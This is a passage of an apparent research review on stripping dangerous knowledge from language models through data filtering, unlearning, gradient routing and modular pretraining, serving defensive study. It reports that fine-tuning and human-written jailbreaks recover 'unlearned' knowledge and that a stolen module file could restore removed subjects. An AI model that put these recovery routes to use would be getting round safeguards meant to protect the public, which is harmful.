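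They also asked the models health questions that people commonly type into search engines, and had Claude judge the replies. Token filtering reduced correct answers tenfold according to one passage of the paper, and up to twentyfold according to another. When asked how adults usually get botulism, the unfiltered model named contaminated food, while the model trained with masking named bullying, peer pressure and social media. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, three filtered models wrote about temperature in the sense of weather. Document filtering did less damage. When asked how to treat a blood clot in an artery, the document-filtered model still suggested anticoagulants, while the model trained with masking called the clot an infection.

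Rathi and Radford found that token filtering slightly reduced performance in biology. In a series of 521-million-parameter models, they varied the share of tokens removed from 3 to 50 per cent. For any given loss of medical ability, token filtering reduced biology performance less than document filtering did. If the strong version of premise 3(b) were correct, performance in biology would have collapsed along with performance in medicine.

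Glarou and Jaggi later repeated the comparison with their own models, and their results are less favourable to token filtering. They measured how much each filter raised a model's loss on the correct answers to exam questions. In models with about a billion parameters, document filtering raised it by 1.27 in medicine and 0.44 in biology, while token filtering raised it by 3.04 in medicine and 1.01 in biology. With both filters, the increase in biology was about a third of the increase in medicine. The two ratios were also close in the three smaller model sizes. This doesn't contradict the earlier finding, because a document filter aggressive enough to do the same damage to medicine as token filtering might have damaged biology even more. But it does suggest that token filtering removes more knowledge without being much more selective.

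*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tested how removing biology from the training data affects a model's knowledge of related subjects. It compared a weak filter, which removed only text labelled as biology, with a strict one that also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The strict filter suppressed biology more but did disproportionate harm to the other subjects, so the weak filter offered the better trade-off. Even the weak filter made the model somewhat worse at those subjects, although it left their text in the corpus.

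Removing one subject from the training data does weaken a model's knowledge of related subjects, but a model can fail medical exams and still retain a good deal of biology. EleutherAI's models, which lost a much narrower part of biology, showed little damage to general ability. None of these experiments tests the hard case the DeepMind researcher described, where the useful fact and the dangerous fact are the same. Filtering out such a fact removes it for all of the model's users, however precise the filter is.

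### When the labels are wrong

Medicine is also easier to filter than weapons because medical text is much more common. Rathi and Radford's classifier disagreed with the autoencoder's labels about 11 per cent of the time, which is tolerable when nearly a fifth of documents are medical. With that error rate on a subject that made up one token in a thousand, a classifier would remove more than a hundred harmless tokens for every dangerous one.

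To find out how much errors matter, the researchers randomly flipped some of the classifier's labels and trained new models on the resulting data. Even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. Further errors did less harm, mostly because little of the benefit remained.

They found that adjusting the classifier's threshold partly solves the problem. A poor classifier can still catch nearly all the medical text if the developer lets it remove a great deal of other text too. As long as some of the harmless text survives, a sufficiently large model can learn the retained subjects from it. This is the bottom row of the table above, with the developer using more computing to train a larger model that makes up for the lost documents. It worked in their experiments with models of up to 521 million parameters, though the more aggressive filters made the models worse in all areas.

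Token classifiers can also learn from rough labels. The researchers had Claude label whole sentences or documents, gave each token the label of its passage, and trained a token classifier on the result. This filter was only slightly worse than the one based on the autoencoder. In another test, they trained a large classifier on the output of a small, weak one. The large classifier corrected some of the small one's mistakes when labeling tokens, but did worse than the small one when labeling documents.

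This is encouraging for subjects where experts have labelled little text, but all these labels ultimately came from models far more capable than the ones being trained. A company building the world's most capable model has no more capable model to get labels from, a problem Rathi and Radford acknowledge. They also point out that their classifier looks for text about medicine, which is not quite the same as text that makes a model better at medicine. A passage on statistics or laboratory technique might help a great deal without mentioning any disease.

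Filtering was also about ten times less effective when the researchers left the first 40 per cent of training unfiltered. A developer who notices a gap in a filter halfway through training can't fully undo the damage by fixing the filter then.

### Training the filtered models further

Rathi and Radford compared filtering with an unlearning method called representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, which trains a finished model to produce scrambled activations on the target subject while keeping its activations on other text unchanged. Before any tampering, RMU looked far better than filtering, because the RMU model's loss on medical text was about three times that of the model trained with token removal. Most of this advantage disappeared within a few steps of fine-tuning on medical papers. Restoring the largest models to the unfiltered model's level took 3 times as much medical text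 with masking as with RMU, and 13 times as much with removal.

These figures, together with the smaller advantage found for document filtering, imply that token removal was nearly nine times as resistant as document filtering. Glarou and Jaggi found a ratio of only 2.2 in their billion-parameter models. Their models were smaller, which may account for some of the difference, but the difference is still a reason not to rely on the higher figure.

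The researchers also tested whether a model can learn to refuse questions about a subject it knows nothing about. It might not, because a model has to recognise a request as dangerous to refuse it, and one that has never read about pathogens may be unable to. Earlier work found a similar problem with toxic language. If the same were true of subject knowledge, filtering would undermine the refusals that developers want as a second safeguard.

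The researchers trained their largest chat models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary requests, then tested them on new questions of both kinds. The model trained with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model and was no more likely to refuse ordinary requests. The model trained with masking refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered one. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

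Rathi and Radford attribute this to how easy the task is for a model with a gap in its training data. The model only needs to notice words it hasn't practised predicting and refuse when it meets them, which doesn't require understanding medicine. Recognising toxic language is harder, because insults are usually made of words the model has seen many times in harmless sentences.

The researchers tested this account with probes. If it is right, a filtered model should be able to separate medicine from everything else but not one branch of medicine from another, since all of medicine is equally unfamiliar. As expected, probes on the filtered models were nearly as good as probes on the unfiltered model at picking out medical tokens, but clearly worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. The account may also explain the poor result for document filtering. That model was still trained on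 medical words scattered through other documents, which would make medicine less distinctly unfamiliar, though the researchers didn't test this.

It also fits the finding by Son and colleagues that refusals from ignorance and refusals for safety share most of their internal signal. A developer can therefore teach a filtered model to decline questions about a whole subject that was filtered out, but probably not to follow different rules for different parts of it. To discuss flu vaccines but decline questions about engineering flu viruses, a model would need to know enough to tell the two apart.

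### The price of discarding data

All this assumes that a developer can remove some harmless text without making the model much worse. Penedo and colleagues found that models do better when developers discard most web text. If that always held, wrongly removing a few million documents would hardly matter. But Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) argue in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* that it no longer holds when computing power is plentiful. Their paper is about filters for quality, not safety, but it is relevant to how much harm removing too much text does.

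They took a random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions. The mildest filter kept half the text and the harshest about 2 per cent. They then trained models of different sizes on each version, repeating the same text many times, and recorded the best loss reached with each on three collections of cleaner text. For the smallest model, with 15 million parameters, most filtered versions beat the raw sample however long training lasted. From 330 million parameters upwards, the raw sample eventually beat all five.

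Mohri and colleagues then deliberately added junk documents to the training data. Documents made of random letters did little harm to large models, and documents with their words in random order helped once the model was big enough and had trained for long enough. Their explanation is that "France" and "Paris" still appear together in a shuffled sentence about the French capital, so a large model can learn that they are connected.

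The researchers project that training on their whole 240-trillion-token archive would overtake training on one standard filtered version only at about 10³⁰ operations, roughly 2,000 times the figure they cite for the largest current training runs and ten times what one forecast expects by 2030. They extrapolated from samples of at most 10 billion tokens and did not account for post-training or synthetic text, which might make low-quality web pages less valuable.

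This result applies only partly to safety filters. EleutherAI's strong filter discarded about 8 per cent of its main corpus, far less than the mildest filter here, and the study measured average loss on general text, which is a poor guide to performance in any one field. Still, the result undermines the idea that discarded text is worthless. A developer with more computing power than data would benefit from almost every document, and so would lose more by using an imprecise filter.

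If a large model can learn from sentences with their words in random order, it may also learn from the few dangerous passages that a filter misses. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, filtering became more effective as models grew, but they think this trend could reverse once models can learn a dangerous skill from a handful of examples. They could not test this because their largest model had only 1.8 billion parameters.

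### Who pays for removing too much

Removing too much knowledge mostly harms people whose legitimate work is close to the dangerous material. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* lists vaccine research, drug discovery, diagnostics and disease surveillance among the fields that AI could speed up, and warns that the same capabilities could make a malicious actor's work easier. A filter broad enough to hinder that actor would probably also hinder work in all four fields.

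Rathi and Radford's definition of medicine includes virology and immunology but not epidemiology, so filtering out medicine affects researchers unevenly. A vaccine researcher would find their model almost useless. It should be more useful to an epidemiologist, though it could discuss how a disease spreads but not what the disease does.

Average scores can hide larger losses in particular subjects. In Glarou and Jaggi's billion-parameter models, token filtering raised the loss on general exam questions by 0.12 and on biology questions by 1.01, about eight times as much. A developer who published only the general result could truthfully say that filtering had done very little damage to the model. Neither pair of researchers measured how much less useful a filtered model would be to a working scientist, which would take larger models and realistic research tasks.

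Users may also have trouble noticing the loss. When a deployment filter blocks a virologist's question, the virologist knows it and can look elsewhere. A model with a gap in its knowledge may instead make something up, as the one that blamed botulism on peer pressure did. That answer is obviously wrong, but a larger model would probably invent more plausible ones. This is a good reason to train filtered models to decline questions on the missing subject, which the refusal experiment suggests is feasible.

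Vetted access to an unfiltered model would spare some researchers the loss of useful knowledge that filtering causes. The developer might not need to train that second model from scratch. Rathi and Radford suggest adding the missing material to the filtered model in further training, which they expect to be fairly efficient for a developer but still expensive for an attacker. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* mentions another option, which is to confine the sensitive knowledge to a few of the model's parameters during training and delete those parameters from the public copy. Either way, somebody has to decide who qualifies for access. A university virology department would presumably get it easily, while a student, a small clinic or a laboratory in a country the developer doesn't serve might have to use the filtered model.

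## Removing knowledge after training or confining it to one part of the model

A developer who filters training data must decide before training what the model should not learn, and then accept the filter's mistakes. Two other approaches let the model learn from the dangerous documents. In unlearning, the developer trains the model as usual, then changes its weights to remove the target knowledge. In confinement, the developer steers that knowledge into a small set of weights during training, and can later delete those weights or switch them off.

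Researchers first studied unlearning because privacy law can require a company to erase one person's records. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, applied it to whole subjects, such as the knowledge behind biological weapons. They also described how, if customers fine-tune a closed model on dangerous text, the provider can run unlearning on the customised version before serving it. Filtering the original training data can't remove what a model learns from later fine-tuning.

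### Removal and suppression

Unlearning can remove an answer from a model's weights or only suppress it, leaving it in the weights but harder to reach. The model may stop answering the question in either case. Refusal training also mostly suppresses answers.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give removal an exact definition. Their example is the founding of the World Health Organization in 1948. Imagine a second world in which the right answer is 1949, and a model trained on that world's text. If the same unlearning procedure truly removes the fact from both models, nobody could tell from the weights which world either came from. In symbols,

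I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where Y is the right answer, θ is the trained weights, U is the unlearning procedure, and I is mutual information, which is 0 when one quantity tells you nothing about another. The definition only suits facts that nobody could guess from general knowledge, such as the choice between two neighbouring years.

Nobody can train a model for every imaginable world, so Deeb and Roger propose a practical test. They make a model unlearn a set of unrelated facts, then retrain it on some of them. The model can't infer the remaining facts from the retrained ones. For example, knowing the year of one event doesn't reveal the year of another. If the model recovers any of the remaining facts anyway, they must have stayed in the weights through the unlearning.

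### How RMU disturbs a model

The best-known method they tested was RMU, which Li and colleagues had introduced and which Rathi and Radford later compared with filtering. Its loss depends on the model's activations instead of its next-word predictions:

loss = ‖h(target text) − c·u‖² + α · ‖h(other text) − h₀(other text)‖²

Here h is the model's activations at a chosen layer, and h₀ is the original model's activations at that layer. The vector u is a random direction, c sets its length, and α sets the weight of the second term. The first term shrinks as passages on the target subject all come to produce the same meaningless pattern of activations. The second keeps activations on all other text close to what they were. Later layers then receive noise whenever the subject comes up, so the model's answers become incoherent.

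RMU acts on only a few neighbouring layers. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) points out that it disturbs them without regard to which features carry the unwanted knowledge. The loss can become very small even though the facts remain in weights that no longer pass on a usable signal.

Li and colleagues reported that neither simple classifiers trained on the model's activations nor automated jailbreaks recovered the knowledge. Later that year, a team that included several of them got past RMU with human-written jailbreaks.

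### Retraining on some facts to recover others

Deeb and Roger applied their test mainly to Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. They used the dates of twentieth-century events, groups of school and university subjects with little overlap, and a version of the WMDP exam without its overlapping questions. In each run they retrained the model on 628 facts and tested it on another 157. They compared RMU with two simpler methods, one that raises the model's loss on the target facts and one that trains it on wrong answers. They counted only unlearning that lowered the model's accuracy on retained subjects by at most 5 per cent.

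Their measure was the recovery rate:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

For knowledge from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88 per cent with every method, so most of that knowledge had remained in the model. The rate slightly overstates how much came back, because a model that guesses among four options gets a quarter of the questions right. If the original model scored 70 per cent, for example, a recovery rate of 88 per cent would mean a score of about 62 per cent, which restores about four fifths of the original's lead over guessing.

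Stronger unlearning did not help. In one series of experiments, Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU until the model's accuracy on retained subjects fell to 25 per cent, no better than guessing. After retraining, the model still recovered most of the dates.

The exception was a set of birthdays of invented people, which the researchers had taught the model by fine-tuning. Two of the three methods kept the recovery rate for these below 35 per cent, close to chance. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning stores facts more superficially than pretraining does. Studies that teach a model made-up facts and then unlearn them may therefore make unlearning look more effective than it is. The retraining was not itself teaching the missing answers, since a model that had never seen any of the birthdays scored only 31 per cent on some of them after training on the rest.

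Passing the test would be weaker evidence than failing it, because if a method hid each fact in its own way, retraining on some facts might not reveal the rest. The test also needs facts that are independent of one another, so it doesn't work for a skill such as programming, where practice on one problem helps with the next.

### Later unlearning methods

Two years later, unlearning researchers still describe much the same problem. *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment* (2026) says that existing methods often hide knowledge rather than erase it. It cites evidence that the knowledge can return when someone merely compresses the model by storing its weights less precisely. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) calls the underlying mechanism poorly understood.

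*RepSelect* (2026) proposes that existing methods mostly change internal patterns that the target subject shares with harmless ones. These changes damage the model's other abilities and are the easiest for fine-tuning to reverse. RepSelect therefore removes the dominant shared directions from each update and changes only what is specific to the target. Across three families of models, the probability of a correct answer after relearning had fallen 4 to 40 times as much as with five older methods. But a large ratio can still describe a small drop. If an older method leaves a drop of 0.1 percentage points after relearning, a drop 40 times as large is only 4 points.

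Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, abandoned attempts to repair the old weights. They trained a model with 100 million parameters on equal amounts of English and Korean, and another of the same size, the "oracle", on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's next-word probabilities on both languages until the two models' outputs were almost identical. Judged by behaviour alone, the bilingual model had lost its Korean. But when the researchers trained both models on Korean text, the bilingual one learned the language far faster.

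The researchers also trained a third model, starting from random weights, to copy the oracle's outputs. It then learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle, because it had no earlier knowledge of the language to recover. The bilingual model's weights still held that knowledge after the same training.

A developer usually has no oracle, since training one would mean filtering the data and starting again. Lee and colleagues found that an ordinary unlearned model can be used instead. They suppressed the target knowledge with RMU or a similar method, then trained a new model to imitate the result. The new model resisted relearning much better than its teacher did, and in some cases nearly as well as a model trained on filtered data. Distillation did not transfer the unwanted knowledge because it no longer appeared in the teacher's outputs.

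Training a fresh model is expensive, so the researchers also tried damaging the unlearned model's weights and repairing them by distillation:

damaged weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise

With α at 0 the model is unchanged, and with both α and β at 1 it starts again from scratch. More damage made the model more resistant and meant more repair. The strongest setting matched perfect filtering with 60 to 80 per cent of the computing of a second full training run, and it needed labels for only 0.01 per cent of the pretraining data. Including the original training run, the total is at least 1.6 runs.

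The method did less well on a realistic target. Lee and colleagues applied a mild version to Google's Gemma 2, with 2 billion parameters, and tested it on WMDP. The model relearned more slowly, but its score on MMLU, the broad exam of general knowledge, fell by about 5 per cent, and some other methods offered a similar trade-off. The researchers attribute this to too little distillation, since they used an amount of text equal to 0.015 per cent of Gemma's original corpus. A company could afford to use much more. Many companies already distil large models into smaller ones to save running costs, and unlearning first would add little expense for them.

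### Steering knowledge into chosen weights

Confinement avoids the search for knowledge that has already spread through a network. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, add a mask to ordinary training that determines which weights each passage may change. In its simplest form,

change in weight w = −η × m(x) × ∂L(x)/∂w

where L(x) is the loss on passage x, η is the size of the step, and m(x) is 1 if that passage may change that weight and 0 if it may not. A developer can let passages on virology change only a reserved group of weights and delete the group after training.

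Filtering out virology passages and gradient routing both require the developer to label them, but gradient routing has an advantage when the labels are incomplete, because of an effect that Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Training on the labelled passages makes the reserved weights good at predicting the subject. Those weights then also help predict the unlabelled passages, which lowers the loss on them and leaves less for the rest of the network to learn. In one experiment, the researchers confined the word "California" to one of the numbers in a model's activations. Words such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" became associated with the same number, although nobody had routed them.

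They tested deletion on a small model trained on children's stories, trying to remove what it had learned from stories about forests and trees. When some of those stories had no label, routing removed more of the knowledge than filtering did, but it also made the model worse at the other stories. They then trained a model with 700 million parameters and routed 20 words related to virology. Deleting the reserved weights at first hurt the model's performance more on ordinary web text than on papers about dangerous biology. After they briefly trained the model on web text to repair it and retrained it on two of the biology papers, the loss remained 0.18 nats higher than before on biology and 0.03 higher on web text, a small difference in the intended direction.

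*Beyond Data Filtering* proposes selective gradient masking, which applies the idea more strictly. Labelled target passages change only the reserved weights in each layer. The method sets those weights to zero while the model trains on a sample of passages known to be harmless, so that the rest of the network learns to work without them. All other passages train the whole model as usual.

To measure how much knowledge escapes, the researchers trained models on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the target, and withheld the labels from a fifth of the Spanish text. The rest of the network learned about as much Spanish from those 144 million unlabelled tokens as an ordinary model would have learned from 965,000, a leak of 0.7 per cent. A filter's leak is 100 per cent by definition, because a model learns normally from whatever the filter misses. The leak shrank as the models grew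 from 8 million to 64 million parameters. These models are tiny, but if the trend continued at larger sizes, it would ease the worry that big models can learn a subject from the few passages a filter overlooks.

The same researchers tried to remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. The masked model needed 92 million tokens of biology text to regain an ordinary model's performance in biology. A model from which RMU had removed biology needed 13 million, and models trained on filtered text needed 85 million with the milder filter and 92 million with the stricter one. Masking was therefore about as durable as filtering and seven times as durable as RMU, but learning everything else took about 5 or 6 per cent more compute. Some of masking's durability may be due to the masked model being slightly weaker overall, because its advantage over the milder filter disappeared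 late in fine-tuning when the researchers compared models with equal general ability.

### One training run, several models

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, turned confinement into a way of giving different users different models. They start from an ordinary network. Each layer contains a block of units called an MLP, and beside it the researchers place a few much smaller blocks, one for each sensitive subject. They call these auxiliary modules. The output of the enlarged block is

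output = core(h) + m₁ × module₁(h) + m₂ × module₂(h) + …

where h is the input to the block and each m is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off.

When the model trains on a virology paper, the core and the virology module both help predict the text. The module always learns from it, and the core learns from it half the time. When the model trains on ordinary text, a randomly chosen module is active a fifth of the time, so that the core works well with or without a module. These proportions are a compromise. In a smaller test, letting the core learn from every sensitive passage made the model better at everything, including the subjects it was supposed to lose. Never letting the core learn from such passages separated the knowledge best but weakened it.

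The four subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics, and code in Lisp, a fairly rare programming language that stood in for a company's private software. The main models had 800 million parameters and were trained on 16 billion tokens of web pages, code and general scientific papers, plus 40 million tokens on each subject. The general papers were processed in the same way as the specialist ones, so that a model without the virology module would not score poorly on virology just because the format of papers was unfamiliar.

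Roland and colleagues report their results as compute ratios. A ratio of 0.6 on virology means a model predicts virology text as well as an ordinary model did 60 per cent of the way through its training. The ratio should be near 1 for subjects the model keeps and low for those it loses. This table comes from a preliminary experiment on children's stories, which used models of 26 million parameters and treated four story topics as the sensitive subjects.

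| Method | Core | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models on filtered data | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| One model with modules | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Unlearning | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

The model with modules behaved almost exactly like the filtered ones, while fine-tuning nearly undid the unlearning. The 800-million-parameter models showed the same pattern on the four real subjects, as did models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters in tests that kept virology and removed the other three. With both filtering and modules, performance on the removed subjects fell further behind as the models grew. The results for the largest models are less certain because the researchers trained the 2- and 5-billion-parameter models only once each, and a change in training procedure made the largest one unexpectedly good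 at virology. The fine-tuning test also used about half a million tokens per subject at every size, which is a smaller fraction of a larger model's training data, so some of the growing resistance to fine-tuning comes from the design of the test.

The researchers then repeated the experiment at 400 million parameters with half the labels missing. The filter let the unlabelled passages through as ordinary text, and the filtered model had a compute ratio of 0.85 on the subjects it was meant to lack. The researchers trained every part of the model with modules on the unlabelled passages, and its ratio on those subjects was 0.60 once the modules were off. However, its ratio on general text was slightly lower, at 0.96 against 0.99. Absorption would explain the result, though Roland and colleagues have not tested that explanation directly. This result matters more than any other on confinement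 for premise 3(a), that developers cannot find the dangerous material, because it suggests that a developer who finds only half of it can still remove much of what the model learned.

A ratio of 0.60 is still a modest loss. It corresponds to a compute slowdown of about 1.7-fold, whereas Rathi and Radford reported about 30-fold for document filtering in their largest models. The two studies calculate the slowdown somewhat differently, and medicine made up nearly a fifth of the documents in Rathi and Radford's study. Each sensitive subject in these experiments made up a quarter of 1 per cent of the text, so even the ordinary model had little specialist knowledge to lose. The experiments are good evidence that modules imitate filtering, but much weaker evidence of how much either method would reduce the danger from a large model.

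### What the saving depends on

The claimed saving in computing is fivefold. A developer who wants a general model and one version for each of the four subjects has to train five models with filtering, but can get all five from one training run with modules. Switching the four modules on or off in different combinations gives 16 versions, and virology performance held up when the researchers switched them all on.

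Using modules saves no training compute for a developer who wants only a public model without dangerous knowledge, since one filtered run is enough. A developer who also wants a complete model saves half. Roland and colleagues also tested a simpler method. They trained a model without the four subjects, then added a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, for each one. With full labels, the adapters matched the modules with the same compute. They did worse when several were active together, and they were no better than filtering when half the labels were missing.

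That comparison matters for how to serve vetted researchers. Rathi and Radford suggested adding the missing material to a filtered model later, but *Beyond Data Filtering* cites evidence that a model may learn less from text added late than from the same text during pretraining. The adapters' good results suggest the difference can be small, at least for short additions to small models.

Nobody has shown that confinement survives the rest of a commercial model's development. Roland and colleagues don't know whether refusal training and other post-training would preserve or weaken the separation, and they measured only prediction loss, not performance on practical tasks. They also expect the added complexity to discourage companies from using the method. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) has since applied gradient routing to models with 8 and 32 billion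 parameters, but to isolate unwanted behaviour during later training rather than to confine what a model learns in pretraining.

Entanglement limits confinement as well as filtering, because a fact with both good and bad uses still has to go in either the core or a module. Cloud and colleagues accept that removing one ability may necessarily harm others that depend on it.

### The full model still exists

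Li and colleagues had already proposed in 2024 giving ordinary users an unlearned model and approved users, such as virologists and security professionals, the original. Confining the knowledge to one module makes this arrangement harder to get around, because a jailbreak on the public version can't reach weights that aren't running. An approved virologist could use the whole model, and the public could use the same model with the virology module turned off.

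It also means that the company has a working model containing all the dangerous knowledge. A developer that filters its training data and trains no second version has no such model for anyone to steal. Modules could make theft easier because they keep the dangerous knowledge in a small, separate part of the model. In the 5-billion-parameter model, each module has about 351 million parameters, or roughly 0.7 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. If the developer had released the core openly and kept the modules back, a thief would need only that file to restore the missing subject.

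A company spends least by serving everyone from one copy of the model and switching modules on for approved users, but the limit then depends on a setting. Roland and colleagues found that turning a module up from zero to full strength restores the model's knowledge of the subject to its ordinary level, with no further training. An error like the one that left Anthropic's biology filters off for contractors could give the wrong people the complete model. The company could prevent that particular mistake by deleting the modules from the public copy and keeping the full version on separate machines, but it would then have to run two systems.

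## Whether models can infer what was left out

Even if a filter removed every document on a dangerous subject, the rest of science would remain in the corpus, and a model might work out some of the missing knowledge from it. Premise 3(c) is that developers cannot prevent this. The forum commenter who replied to O'Brien thought it followed from the same mechanisms that make models useful.

People have done something similar. In May 1964, the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California began paying three physicists, who had just finished their doctorates and had never worked on weapons, to design a nuclear weapon using only unclassified information. The project, called the Nth Country Experiment, ended in April 1967 after three person-years of work, and the laboratory's weapons experts apparently judged the design credible. The physicists could still learn the relevant physics without access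 to the key documents. They also had advanced training, some technical support and more than two years to think, which matters when comparing them with a language model.

### Facts that no single document states

Researchers call it out-of-context reasoning when a model draws a conclusion from information in its training data that is not in its prompt. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) traces the idea to Berglund and colleagues, who in 2023 fine-tuned a model on descriptions of invented chatbots, including one called Pangolin that speaks German. When they prompted the model as Pangolin, it replied in German.

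Pangolin's language was stated in the training data, but Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether models could learn a fact that no training example states. For example, a corpus might never name a certain city but give its distance from many others. Several of those distances together are enough to identify the city, though any one of them fits thousands of places. The researchers built five fine-tuning tasks in which the examples jointly implied a hidden fact in this way. The fine-tuned models could state the fact and use it in tasks unlike those they had trained on, without writing out any reasoning first. Fine-tuning sometimes worked even when the models failed to learn from the same kind of examples in a prompt.

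GPT-4 was better than the older GPT-3.5 at inferring what was left out, which suggests that more capable models infer more. Models can also infer what behaviour they are being trained to display, according to work cited in *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025). In an example from *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, models fine-tuned to keep choosing the risky option described themselves as risky.

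These results show that a model can learn a fact that no document states, which rules out the simplest defence of filtering. They are weaker evidence of how much a model would infer from a filtered corpus. Treutlein and colleagues chose examples that contained sufficient clues, and fine-tuned the models on little else. In a real corpus, the clues to a dangerous fact would be scattered among hundreds of millions of other documents. Those clues might not be enough to establish the fact, and a broad filter would remove some of them. The researchers called for more realistic tasks that are relevant to safety.

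### Models that have read nothing since 1930

Training a model only on old text leaves a much larger gap in its knowledge. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and scientific journals. It cites Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

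In their own, more modest tests, they measured the model's prediction error per byte on nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the New York Times, to gauge how unexpected each one was. The error rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Some of the rise may reflect new vocabulary, but the model clearly did not predict much of what happened later in the century.

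Levine and colleagues also asked models trained on the old text to write short programs in Python, a programming language from decades after the cutoff. Each prompt included a few example programs, and each model had 100 attempts at each problem. The models solved far fewer problems than otherwise identical models trained on modern web pages, though their scores rose slowly with more training. Every correct answer was either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In one case, the prompt included a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

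This is weak evidence against premise 3(c), because a corpus that ends in 1930 offers much less to infer from than a filtered modern one. It lacks computing and everything people later wrote with computing in mind, whereas a filter for dangerous biology leaves in nearly all the related biology. The old-text models also learn poorly for their size. In one experiment, models trained on standard machine transcriptions of old pages learned only 30 per cent as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same pages. Simple cleaning raised this to 70 per cent.

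The project also shows how easily a leak can look like an inference. An earlier version of the model knew about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the laws of the New Deal, and the 13-billion-parameter version knows some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany afterwards. No reader would conclude that the models had deduced these facts. Levine and colleagues blame imperfect filtering, which can let in misdated documents or old books with modern introductions. If a filtered model knew some dangerous chemistry, an evaluator would find it much harder to tell whether the model had inferred it or read it in a document the filter missed.

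*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a more systematic check on a model with an earlier cutoff. The researchers collected 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025, measured how surprising the model found each one, and asked it a question about each. They treat a correct answer about an event after the cutoff as a sign of leakage. But they note that a model may have read about an event and still fail to recall it, so a wrong answer does not prove that the filter worked.

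### Withholding a skill but not the text

To measure inference properly, researchers need to control exactly what a model learns from. Marosi and Antal (2026) did this mostly with chess in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*. They trained models to predict the next move in a game, with each move represented as one token. In about 7 per cent of positions, a player is in check, which means their king is under attack and they must deal with the threat at once.

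Marosi and Antal kept every move in the chess games but counted only a chosen share of the replies to check towards the training loss. The model can read the uncounted replies but isn't directly trained to predict them, as with Rathi and Radford's masking. Marosi and Antal also withheld skills from models trained on Othello (another board game), nested brackets, the strings of characters chemists use to describe molecules, and ordinary web text. The largest models had 3 billion parameters for chess and 7 billion for web text.

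The researchers scored each chess model by comparing the probability it gave to legal replies to check with the probability it gave to moves that left the king in check. To separate the effect of withholding examples from general progress, they compared models with the same background loss, the prediction error on everything except the withheld skill.

Models trained on 10 per cent of the replies to check still learned the skill, but their background loss had to fall by a further 0.29 to 0.49 nats before they matched models trained on all of them. Removing an equal number of randomly chosen moves caused no delay. The delay was nearly the same for models of 10 million and 3 billion parameters, so results from small models could be used to predict the delay in large ones. In web text, Marosi and Antal used models with up to 1 billion parameters to predict the delays of six skills in 7-billion-parameter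 models, and were off by 0.058 nats on average. A developer could estimate a filter's effect this way before paying for a large training run.

Removing whole games that contained a check, as a document filter would, was slightly less effective. With the same share of replies left, the delay was 78 to 87 per cent as long.

### Chess models that never saw a check

Models that can still read replies to check may learn the skill from them. Marosi and Antal therefore trained another set of models, with 10 to 163 million parameters, only on games without a check, which make up about 9 per cent of games.

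They then showed these models the first check in each of about 1,700 new games. Among the legal replies, the models gave the highest probability to the human player's move in 65 to 68 per cent of cases, compared with 68 to 71 per cent for ordinary models. Always picking the most common move would have been right 41 per cent of the time, and guessing 29 per cent.

The result is impressive, but it excludes illegal moves. The models that had never seen a check assigned only 45 to 52 per cent of their probability to legal replies, compared with 85 to 91 per cent for ordinary models. If their moves were sampled from these probabilities, about half would be illegal. The models had learned to recognise good moves but had only partly learned that a check must be answered.

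The models that had never seen a check still learned some of what was left out. The researchers found more than 18,000 pairs of positions in which one move is legal only on the first board and another is legal only on the second. A model that ignored the board could never prefer the legal move both times. The smallest of these models did so for 65 per cent of the pairs and the largest for 78 per cent, while ordinary models did so for 93 to 97 per cent. When the researchers used each game only once, the figures for the models that had never seen a check fell to between 57 and 72 per cent.

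The models probably learned this from the way people play when they are not in check. Players never move their king onto an attacked square or move away a piece that is shielding it, because the rules forbid both. When Marosi and Antal also withheld the moves from positions where such a mistake was possible, the help a model got from the rest of the corpus fell by an estimated 63 per cent. Withholding random groups of positions reduced it by 33 or 19 per cent, roughly in proportion to the number withheld. A developer who wants to stop a model from inferring a skill can therefore remove related material too, but this also removes more useful knowledge.

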